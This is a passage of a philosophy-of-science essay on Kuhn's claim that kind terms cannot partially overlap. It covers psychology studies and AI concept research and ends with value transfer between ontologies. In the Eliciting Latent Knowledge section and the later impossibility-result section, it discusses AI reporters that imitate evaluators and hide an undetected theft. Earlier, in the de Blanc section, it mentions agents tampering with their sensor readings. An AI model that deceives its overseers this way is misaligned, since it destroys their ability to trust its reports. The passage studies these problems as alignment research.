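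Mizrahi also argues that the thesis has no predictive value unless it holds for most competing theories. That doesn't follow, since "roads are slippery when they are icy" is a useful prediction even where most roads are dry. Similarly, if cross-cutting kinds tend to cause a certain sort of error, we can use the thesis to decide where to look for it, however many revolutions the thesis applies to.

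### Children and second names

Psychologists can study the effect of different kinds by controlling which words people learn, which historians can't do with past disputes. Andersen, Barker and Chen (1996), in *Kuhn's Mature Philosophy of Science and Cognitive Psychology*, argue that psychological research supports Kuhn's account of concepts independently of its success in the history of science. The best-known finding, that people treat some members of a kind as better examples than others, supports Kuhn's account of learning from examples. It doesn't bear directly on the no-overlap principle, since kinds can overlap as easily without defining features as with them.

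In a study of how children learn words, *Children's Use of Mutual Exclusivity to Constrain the Meanings of Words* (1988), Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three-year-olds pairs of objects. The children knew the name of one object, such as a banana, but not of the other, such as a cherry pitter. When the experimenter asked for an object by a made-up name, the children picked the unfamiliar one about four times in five. Children who heard no new name picked it only a little more than half the time. Those who heard the made-up name acted as if an object that already had a name couldn't have another.

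In other studies from the same paper, the experimenter used a picture to teach children a new word and asked whether the word named the whole object or a part of it. If the children already knew a name for the whole, as with a fish, they usually said that "dorsal fin" named a part. If they didn't, as with a lung, they usually thought that "trachea" named the whole.

Markman called the assumption mutual exclusivity. It resembles Kuhn's principle but is much stricter, because it also rules out calling the same animal both a spaniel and a dog. A child who never gave it up couldn't learn the hierarchies that Kuhn thought lexicons contain. So it can only be a default, and later work has shown that children drop it fairly easily. Terry Kit-fong Au and Mariko Glusman found in 1990 that preschool children accepted a second name for an animal when they understood that the name came from another language.

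The default also seems to depend on experience. In *Monolingual, Bilingual, Trilingual* (2009), Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker tested 48 infants aged 17 and 18 months. When they heard a new word, infants learning one language looked towards the unfamiliar object, those learning two did so only marginally, and those learning three did not. Molly Lewis and colleagues combined the published experiments in *The Role of Developmental Change and Linguistic Experience in the Mutual Exclusivity Effect* (2020) and confirmed the effect. Its strength varied greatly with age, however, and their own experiments suggested that experience with language is part of the reason. These findings make it less likely that every lexicon has a built-in ban on overlap.

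It is also unclear whether the children were reasoning about kinds. In 2001 Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson told three-year-olds a fact about one of two unfamiliar objects, such as that it had been a present, and then asked for an object by mentioning a different fact. The children tended to choose the other object. They may have thought that a speaker who wanted the first one would have mentioned the fact that speaker and child both knew. This reasoning doesn't involve the contradictory expectations that Kuhn used to defend his principle.

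### Foods that belong to two kinds

Adults easily hold cross-cutting kinds when the kinds serve different purposes. Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy (1999), in *Food for Thought*, ran seven studies of how American students classify food. When asked what categories various foods belong to, students commonly named both types of food, such as meats or vegetables, and categories based on the occasion for eating it, such as breakfast foods or snacks. These categories cross-cut, since bacon is both a meat and a breakfast food, a steak is usually only a meat, and cereal is only a breakfast food.

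When the students sorted foods into groups, they relied mostly on the type of food. Categories based on occasions came to mind less readily than those based on food type, but more readily than categories the experimenters had made up.

The last two studies are the most relevant to Kuhn, because they tested expectations. The students learned that a food had some unfamiliar property and judged which other food was likely to share it. They relied on the food's type for properties concerning what it was made of, and on the occasion for properties concerning when people eat it. The students therefore treated both sorts of category as projectible.

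Simone Nguyen and Murphy (2003), in *An Apple Is More Than Just a Fruit*, found that four- and seven-year-olds also put the same food into both sorts of category. The seven-year-olds, and to some extent the four-year-olds, chose the appropriate category when they made predictions.

These results contradict the no-overlap principle as Kuhn worded it in 1990. They are compatible with his later version, which applies only within a contrast set. "Meat" contrasts with "vegetable", and "breakfast food" contrasts with "snack", so "meat" and "breakfast food" are in different sets and can overlap. The results don't show what happens when two theories compete to explain the same facts. A person can believe in both meats and breakfast foods, but ray theorists and wave theorists made different predictions about the same beam of light.

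### Containers in three languages

In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt and colleagues compared communities whose words divide the same objects differently. They showed photographs of 60 ordinary containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Some participants named the objects, and others sorted them by similarity.

When each object was assigned its most common name, English speakers had seven names, Spanish speakers fifteen and Chinese speakers five. The largest groups were "jar" in English, with 19 objects, "frasco" in Spanish, with 28, and "ping" in Chinese, with 40. The languages differed in more than how finely they divided the objects. Spanish speakers used several names for what English speakers call bottles, including a separate word for a baby's bottle. "Bottle" and "frasco" partially overlap, since some small bottles are both, a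 baby's bottle is only a bottle, and many jars are only frascos.

The three groups agreed much more closely about which containers were similar than about what to call them. This fits poorly with Kuhn's view that learning a community's kind terms means learning which similarities and differences count. If names followed only the similarities people notice, groups that named the containers so differently should also have disagreed about similarity. Malt and colleagues suggested that the history of each language affects how its words spread from one object to another. English speakers may call an oddly shaped plastic container a bottle because an earlier container for the same product had that name.

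The finding supports the idea that people with cross-cutting words can still compare things on a shared basis. However, the participants had no theory of containers to defend. Sundevall and Gadow could both see that a screamer's feet differ from a duck's, but they disagreed about how much this should matter for classification. Sorting jars by general resemblance doesn't test that kind of disagreement.

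*How Bilinguals Solve the Naming Problem* (Ameel et al., 2005) extended this work to Belgium, comparing people who spoke only Dutch or only French with people who had grown up speaking both. The bilinguals' naming in the two languages was more alike than that of the two monolingual groups. They had moved towards a shared set of boundaries rather than keeping two separate sets. Kuhn thought a bilingual must always remember which community he is addressing, but these bilinguals apparently managed without remembering it perfectly. Such confusion matters more in physics, where mixing up two senses of "polarised" leads to wrong predictions, than in everyday speech, where someone who uses the wrong word for a jar will probably still be understood.

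## Whether AI systems' concepts cross-cut human ones

If an AI system used a kind that partially overlaps one of ours and formed expectations about that kind's members, it would differ from us roughly as Copernicus differed from Ptolemy. Applying Kuhn's argument to AI is an inference, because he wrote about scientific communities, and AI researchers who study concepts mostly ask how similar a system's concepts are to ours, not whether the two sets of kinds cross-cut.

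It is also harder to say what an AI system's kinds are. A language model uses the words "dog" and "planet" much as people do, because it learned them from text that people wrote. But a neural network also turns each word or picture into long lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its output from them. Researchers look for the system's concepts in these lists, as groups of inputs with similar numbers or as directions in which the numbers vary. A system could therefore use "dog" for all and only dogs while its internal groupings divide animals differently.

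### When one agent can express another's concept

There is a mathematical reason to expect some concepts to carry over. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat a concept as a latent variable, which is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. The theorem uses these conditions:

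1. Agreement: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
2. Mediation: once we know the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one gives no further information about the other. This must hold for Alice's latent in her model and for Bob's in his.
3. Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the value of Alice's latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is "natural". Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

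Suppose a factory puts two packets of beads in each box. Both packets in a box have the same colour, red or blue, but the number of beads in each varies at random. Alice explains what the packets have in common by their colour. This is a natural latent, because opening either packet reveals the colour, and once we know the colour, we can learn nothing more about the second packet from the first (mediation). Bob explains it by the machine that filled the box. If one machine filled some boxes with red beads and others with blue, we could know the machine and still learn the second packet's colour from the first, so mediation would fail. For mediation to hold, each machine must use only one colour, so Bob can work out the colour from the machine.

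Redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose an odd latent. He could use the contents of the first packet as his latent, since knowing them leaves nothing more to learn about that packet. He could also use the contents of the second. Alice's latent is a function of each of these possible latents only if either packet alone is enough to determine it.

The theorem guarantees that Bob can define Alice's concept, but their kinds can still partially overlap. Suppose machines 1 and 2 use red beads, machines 3 and 4 use blue, and Bob has a word for boxes from the two oldest machines, 2 and 3. That kind partially overlaps "red box", but he can still define a red box as one from machine 1 or 2. He is in the same position as the zoologist with the sailors who call whales fish.

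The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves her, on average, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the two batches can easily give different results.

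It is less clear how many human concepts the theorem covers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. Their more realistic examples are quantities such as the temperature of a gas, which we can estimate from any small part of it, and nobody has shown that "dog" or "planet" meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes that the AI system and people make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to observations that the system predicts better, though it still applies to those that both predict alike. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers disagreed about the phases of Venus, but both could estimate from any few decades of records how often Mars reverses direction among the stars. The theorem would lead us to expect that quantity to survive the Copernican revolution, as it did, but gives no similar reason to expect "planet" to survive.

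### Convergence between networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different networks arrive at similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where they proposed that networks with different designs and training data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. They argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

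To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model's representations and measured the fraction that the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the fraction reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also noted that developers often try to make systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

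In 2026, Gröger and colleagues questioned the trend itself in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that larger models can get higher similarity scores for statistical reasons. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger's team corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. The trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but remained for measures based on near neighbours. As models got larger, their representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart items were.

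Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when researchers compare many layers of two networks, keep only the highest score and correct that score. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that without an account of what gives a representation its content, a high score may reflect only a spurious correlation.

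Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not settle whether kinds cross-cut. The English, Spanish and Chinese speakers in Malt's study largely agreed about which containers were alike, yet their words sorted the containers into partially overlapping categories. Two networks could likewise arrange a set of objects identically but draw category boundaries in different places. This research measures only similarity, and mostly between models.

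### Which object is the odd one out?

Psychologists study similarity by showing people pictures of three objects and asking which object is least like the other two. Researchers can run the same test on a vision network by finding which two of the three pictures have the most similar representations and treating the third as the odd one out.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's training data and objective affected how well it agreed with people much more than its size and design, which had essentially no effect. Networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others poorly, such as royal or sports-related objects. A linear adjustment of the representations, fitted to people's choices in one dataset, substantially improved agreement in two others. This suggests that the representations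 already contained much of the information people use but weighted it differently.

Mahner and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to find out what those weights were. They fitted a small number of interpretable dimensions to people's choices, and did the same with a network's simulated choices on 20 million triplets. People relied mainly on what the objects are or are for, while the network relied much more on how they look. To take an invented example, people might pair a lemon with a strawberry because both are fruit, while a network might pair it with a tennis ball because both are round and yellow. Many of the network's dimensions made sense to people, but they only approximated the human ones.

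Some evidence also suggests that what networks have in common is closer to human thinking than what makes each network different. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* divides the dimensions of 162 vision models into those that recur across models and those more specific to one model. The recurring half predicted people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the specific half. Guessing would give 33%, so even the recurring half predicts rather poorly, and the result supports the idea of convergence only weakly.

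Language models also match human concepts better in some areas than in others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models matched people well on qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5. These are old models, and the gap may have narrowed since.

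All these results concern differences in similarity. Different weights can lead to cross-cutting kinds, as they did when Sundevall and Gadow classified birds, but measuring the weights doesn't show that the kinds cross-cut. That would require comparing which things belong to each kind.

### Human categories and a model's clusters

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, come closer to comparing memberships. They used three classic psychological datasets from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. They used an algorithm to group more than 40 language models' representations of these words by similarity, into as many clusters as there were human categories.

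Shani and colleagues compared the clusters with the human categories using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. At each model's best layer, the score was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. So in this test, too, increasing a model's size did little to improve its match with human categories. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the representations.

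A score of 0.55 shows that the clusters and the categories differ, but not how. They can't differ only because one sorting is finer than the other throughout, since the finer one would have more groups. That leaves at least two possibilities. Suppose a person and two systems each sort two oaks, two beeches, two pines and two firs into three groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
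| Person | Oaks | Beeches | Pines and firs |
| System A | Oaks and beeches | Pines | Firs |
| System B | Oaks and pines | Beeches | Firs |

System A differs from the person in the same way the two foresters differed from each other. Each draws a distinction that the other omits, and no two groups partially overlap. System B's first group partially overlaps the person's third, because pines belong to both, oaks only to the system's group, and firs only to the person's. Both systems still get the same score, because each sorting shares exactly one bit of information with the person's, and the two systems' groups are the same sizes, which makes the correction for chance the same.

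With so many items and such imperfect agreement, some of the models' clusters very probably do partially overlap human categories. But these clusters may not be the models' own kinds, because the algorithm created them and the researchers chose how many there would be. Nobody tested whether a model generalizes unfamiliar properties from some members of a cluster to the others. The datasets also deliberately include poor examples of the human categories, such as a bat among the birds and a bandaid among the clothes. A model that separated the bat from the birds would apparently score lower for it, though most people would separate them too.

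Shani and colleagues also tested whether models rank the members of a category as people do. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers measured how close each item's representation was to that of the category's name, and compared this with people's ratings. Most of the correlations were below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. This is again a difference in similarity, which could exist even if the model and people classified exactly the same things as birds. The test also covered only the representations of the words, so a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

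None of these studies directly tests whether an AI system uses kinds that partially overlap human ones. A researcher could adapt Ross and Murphy's test with foods and record which items a system predicts will share an unfamiliar property. If its predictions consistently followed a group that partially overlaps a human kind, the system would have a cross-cutting kind in Kuhn's sense. That kind might still be compatible with the human one, as "breakfast food" is with "meat". The two would conflict, as in the case of "planet", only if the system's predictions also contradicted ours.

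### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts. They think some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem to be shared would differ on close inspection. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", OpenAI's name for a single unit it found in a network in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that the unit probably doesn't track exactly what people call sentiment.

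They describe it as a machine concept with "some overlap with human concepts", which sounds like Kuhn's condition. But they don't list texts that fall under one concept and not the other, so partial overlap is only a plausible guess.

They also consider the objection that larger models will close the gap without any new words. They reply that the gap will probably widen once machines outperform people, because people don't yet understand how to do what they can't do. This doesn't quite follow, because a system could outperform people while using the same kinds, for example by looking further ahead in a game than anyone can. Their stronger point is that people still can't explain why a meaningless change to one word of a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer.

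A second objection is that English is already sufficient, since we can always describe a machine's concept in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues' reply is more relevant to Kuhn. They accept that such a phrase may exist for any concept, but argue that long descriptions make communication slow. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words such as "houseboat". They make the same point with the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which they explain in a short English phrase. So they think new words are needed for convenience, whereas Kuhn thought that some statements can't be made at all without changing the taxonomy.

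They also show how a person and a model could share a new word, by adding it to the model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it. They made one word for a human idea of how long an answer should be and another for the model's own idea of a good answer. The second word is relevant to the no-overlap principle because some answers may be good only in the model's sense and others only in ours. English speakers can still use both words without contradiction, as long as they don't expect every answer that is good in the model's sense to be good in theirs. The subscript makes it easier to keep the two senses apart, as Kuhn thought a bilingual must.

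### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Chess allows a cleaner comparison than language because AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, so it can't have copied its concepts from human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. Such a prediction works like an approximate definition of the human concept in the network's terms.

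The match may be worse in the layers that contribute most to a network's play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Human concepts are evidently harder to recover from the deeper layers, but the fall in accuracy doesn't show what those layers represent. They could encode finer distinctions, cross-cutting ones or the same ones in a more complicated form.

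Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its representations for directions that separate the lines of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the program could learn from examples of it and AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same sort.

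The grandmasters' scores improved, and in the version published in 2025 Schut and colleagues conclude that people can learn something new from a machine even at the highest level of play. The study had only four players and no control group, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Some may have come from practice, or from easier puzzles in the second round.

The grandmasters learned from examples and corrections, without a definition, which is how Kuhn thought people learn kind terms. But they didn't learn a word, and Schut and colleagues point out that using puzzles avoids the need for a shared language. The test measured whether a player found AlphaZero's move, not whether he could tell which positions fall under the concept, and a strong player can sometimes find the right move by calculation alone. Kuhn's child, by contrast, has learned "swan" when he applies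 it to the same birds as other speakers do.

The study therefore shows at most that people can learn from a machine something they had no word for. This fits with Kuhn's view, since he always held that people can learn what they can't translate. The grandmasters' learning would count as language learning in his sense if they named the concept and agreed on which new positions it applies to. Researchers could then compare those positions with the ones players already call sacrifices or attacks to find out whether AlphaZero's concept is a special case of a familiar one or cuts across it.

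## Carrying values stated in human kinds into an AI's concepts

People state most of their values in terms of human kinds. A doctor wants her patients to be healthy, and a farmer wants to sell ripe fruit. An AI system that acts for them has to pick out the healthy patients or the ripe fruit, and if its kinds cut across theirs, no single one of its kinds will do this. AI researchers call the general problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties in a model of the world.

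### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a farm grows two varieties of a fruit. The first turns from green to red as it ripens, and the second turns from red to green. The farmer values a ripe fruit at 1 and an unripe one at 0, whatever its colour. A sorting machine has only two kinds, R for red fruit and S for green fruit.

| Situation | Variety | Condition | Machine's kind | Value to the farmer | Share of crop, year 1 | Share of crop, year 2 |
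|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Ripe | R | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Second | Ripe | S | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Second | Unripe | R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | First | Unripe | S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

"Ripe" and R partially overlap, because situation 1 belongs to both, situation 2 only to "ripe" and situation 3 only to R. The farmer can't tell the machine to value ripe fruit, but he can give each of its kinds the average value of the fruit in it. In year 1 these averages are

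R: (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.8

S: (0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.2.

If the machine fills a box with red fruit, about 80% of the fruit will be ripe, compared with 50% in a box filled at random. A machine with only these two kinds can't do better than this.

In year 2 the second variety supplies most of the crop. The true averages are now 0.2 for red fruit and 0.8 for green. The machine still picks red fruit, so only 20% of its box is ripe, which is worse than picking at random. The change doesn't show up in its records, because half the crop is red in both years.

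If the four situations have probabilities p₁ to p₄, red fruit is worth p₁/(p₁ + p₃) on average and green fruit is worth p₂/(p₂ + p₄). Red fruit therefore ranks above green exactly when p₁p₄ > p₂p₃. In year 1, p₁p₄ is 0.16 and p₂p₃ is 0.01. In year 2 these values are swapped, so the ranking reverses.

The machine might cause the change itself. If it pays growers more for red fruit, growers of the second variety have a reason to pick before the fruit turns green. Situation 3 then becomes more common and situation 2 rarer.

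The same problem arises whenever one of the machine's kinds contains things that people value differently, even if no kinds partially overlap. If the machine had a separate kind for each of the four situations, its taxonomy would refine the farmer's and could represent his values exactly in any year.

### What the machine can express

No formula using only R and S defines "ripe". The swapping test proves this, since exchanging a ripe red fruit with an unripe red one leaves R and S unchanged. The farmer can preserve an average and keep it up to date by cutting open a sample of fruit each week and recalculating, which would have corrected the ranking in year 2. But even an up-to-date average doesn't separate ripe red fruit from unripe red fruit, so the machine will never fill a box with only ripe fruit.

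Suppose the machine also has words for the two varieties. It can then define a ripe fruit as one that is "red and of the first variety, or green and of the second". This definition picks out only situations 1 and 2. The machine can give them a value of 1 and the others 0, and no change in the crop will make these values wrong, even though R still partially overlaps "ripe".

This definition might be hard to find in a real system. In both years exactly half of each variety is ripe, so variety helps us predict ripeness only if we also know the colour. A researcher who searched the machine's concepts for those that best match "ripe" would pass over variety. Studies that measure how closely an AI system's concepts resemble ours can therefore miss a concept that we need for a definition.

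The machine could also learn "ripe" from examples and corrections, as Kuhn's child learned "swan", and keep it as a second taxonomy beside its own. This works only if the machine detects something other than colour that differs between situations 1 and 3, such as the smell of the fruit.

A machine that keeps a human taxonomy alongside its own resembles Kuhn's bilingual historian, who doesn't use the old chemists' terms for his own predictions. If the machine treated "ripe" this way, it could score the fruit in front of it but couldn't decide which trees to water, because that requires predicting which trees will bear ripe fruit. It therefore needs beliefs that connect the two taxonomies. It can form them for "ripe" and "red", because these terms carry no conflicting expectations. Where expectations do conflict, the machine can learn which things belong to the human kind without adopting what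 people expect of them. For example, a Copernican robot asked to photograph every Ptolemaic planet could include the sun without believing that the sun orbits the earth.

### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the most explicit procedure for carrying values from one set of concepts to another. It considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each state of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the function no longer applies to anything, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

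An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensor readings, which don't depend on its model. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to change the world, and it might find it easier to tamper with the readings. His method instead translates the utility function:

1. Write both models in the same form. Each has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading, again with certain probabilities.
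2. Look for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map may be uncertain. It can send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3.
3. Look for a second map that runs back from the old model to the new.
4. Choose the two maps so that each model can do the other's work. If we translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also nearly agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures each disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and minimises the total.
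5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. A computer search found several pairs of maps. The best pair sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the new middle position to each of the two old inner positions with probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, which is surely what we would want.

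De Blanc remarks that we can nearly recover the original information after translating there and back, which is true of the end positions but not of the middle one. By his own figures, an agent in the middle of the five positions returns there with a probability of only 0.276, and ends up in each neighbouring position with a probability of about 0.36. This loss does no harm here because the agent doesn't care which of the three inner positions it is in.

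We can apply the method to the fruit by treating "ripe" and "unripe" as the states of the old model, and R and S as the states of the new one. Suppose the only action is to wait, and both models predict that fruit doesn't change in the meantime. The models then agree equally well whether φ maps R to "ripe" or to "unripe". We can't use the names of the states to choose between these maps, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models. We need a reading that both models predict. Suppose people who eat the fruit report "sweet" if it was ripe and "sour" if it wasn't. In year 1 the machine expects "sweet" for 80% of red fruit and 20% of green.

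If the method matched only these reports, φ would send R to "ripe" with probability 0.8, and R and S would get the averages we calculated earlier. But it also tries to make each state return to itself after a round trip. Let a be the probability that φ sends R to "ripe" and S to "unripe". The best map back sends "ripe" to R and "unripe" to S with certainty, and the total disagreement is then, apart from a constant,

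−5.6 ln a − 0.4 ln(1 − a).

This is smallest at a = 5.6/6, or about 0.93, so red fruit gets a utility of 0.93 although only 80% of it is ripe. If we give the machine a second action that also does nothing to the fruit, the utility rises to 0.96. An action with no effect on the fruit shouldn't make red fruit more valuable, so this looks like a defect in how the method combines the disagreements.

The method does better with the change in year 2. The eaters now report that most red fruit is sour. If the machine updates its model and someone recalculates φ, the ranking reverses, as it should. If the new model had all four situations as states, φ would map both ripe ones to "ripe" and the values would carry over exactly.

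The main objection is that the method produces a map even if no state of the new model corresponds to anything people value. It then assigns R an average utility, which doesn't show the agent whether every red fruit is fairly good or most are perfect and the rest worthless. An agent that knew the second was true would have a reason to look for a better test of ripeness. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It requires finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones.

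### Asking the system what it knows

De Blanc's method also requires both models to be written as explicit tables of probabilities, which nobody can do for a large neural network. We might instead train the network to answer questions in our terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with equipment too complicated for its owners to operate. A network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out whichever sequence leads to a video that people like. But a plan in which a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake also produces a good video. The network must represent the theft in some way to predict that video correctly. The paper therefore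 proposes adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses its internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the reporter on simple cases in which they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, works out the human kinds from the network's own. The network might record what is at each point in space, while people distinguish only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of these places contains it. In effect, it has a definition of each human kind in the network's vocabulary.

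The other reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would say after watching the predicted video. It gives the right answers as long as people can tell what happened. After an undetectable theft, it will report that the diamond is safe. If people mislabelled some training cases, the human simulator would score higher than the translator, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the translator and find a counterexample to each. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only definitions. But the definitions get longer as the network's concepts get further from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the difference is large enough, the simulator is simpler. Cross-cutting kinds could make the problem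 worse by lengthening the definitions, even if every human kind is definable.

Another proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across many similar situations, since a human simulator might report tampering in one and deny it in another where the evidence is slightly harder to see. One objection is that a bad reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent. A third proposal is to search for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions, then have people use it to label harder cases. But that model might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to answer questions about either.

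Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the system's concepts are neither more detailed than ours nor more general. Cross-cutting kinds seem to be a simple example, although the researchers don't describe the mismatches in those terms. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the difficulty more precise. It defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. In its example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. The paper proves that if the engineer makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will be dishonest, because it will give the engineer's answer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training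 but would make some on harder code, training may still produce a system that imitates the engineer, provided the training method accepts any system that performs well enough.

This second result leaves open whether the problem can be solved, because it shows only that training may go wrong and applies only to methods that judge a system by its behaviour. A method that examined the network's internal workings might be able to favour the translator. Friedl and colleagues suggest experiments of this sort but offer no solution.

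Their proofs also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. So a system might imitate its evaluators even if its kinds matched ours exactly, and a perfect translation between taxonomies wouldn't make it honest. They leave open what honesty would mean if a question were about something with no counterpart in the system's model. By their definition, a machine with a variable for ripeness would be honest if it called every red fruit "ripe" in year 1, since that is its best guess, but a machine without that variable would have no best guess to report.

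Even a reporter that translated perfectly would not be enough for every value. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions with a clear answer, like whether the diamond is in the room, but many disputes about values concern unclear cases. They hope that plain facts will be enough, because people could ask the system to keep humans safe, keep their options open and leave the difficult questions to future people. That hope is reasonable if "safe" has a clear enough meaning in the cases that matter.

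### Definitions and new cases

Suppose the farm has so far grown only the first variety. Half its fruit is in situation 1, half is in situation 4, and the other two have never occurred. In every record the farmer has, "red" and the longer definition that mentions the variety both pick out exactly the ripe fruit. The two definitions disagree once someone plants the second variety. Fitting all the known cases therefore doesn't show which definition is right for new ones, but in this example the farmer can find out by tasting the fruit.

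In other cases nobody can find the answer by looking more closely. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines an agent whose only goal is to make diamonds. Its programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent learns nuclear physics, it might sensibly redefine a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus. It then has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The programmers' definition doesn't settle this, because they didn't know about neutrons.

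This hardly matters with diamonds, but the same thing happens with "person". If we redefine a person in terms of parts of the brain and mental abilities, we will implicitly decide whether a chimpanzee is one. Chimpanzees have some of the abilities but not others. We may know all the facts about their brains and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees, so whoever chooses the new definition is making a moral decision.

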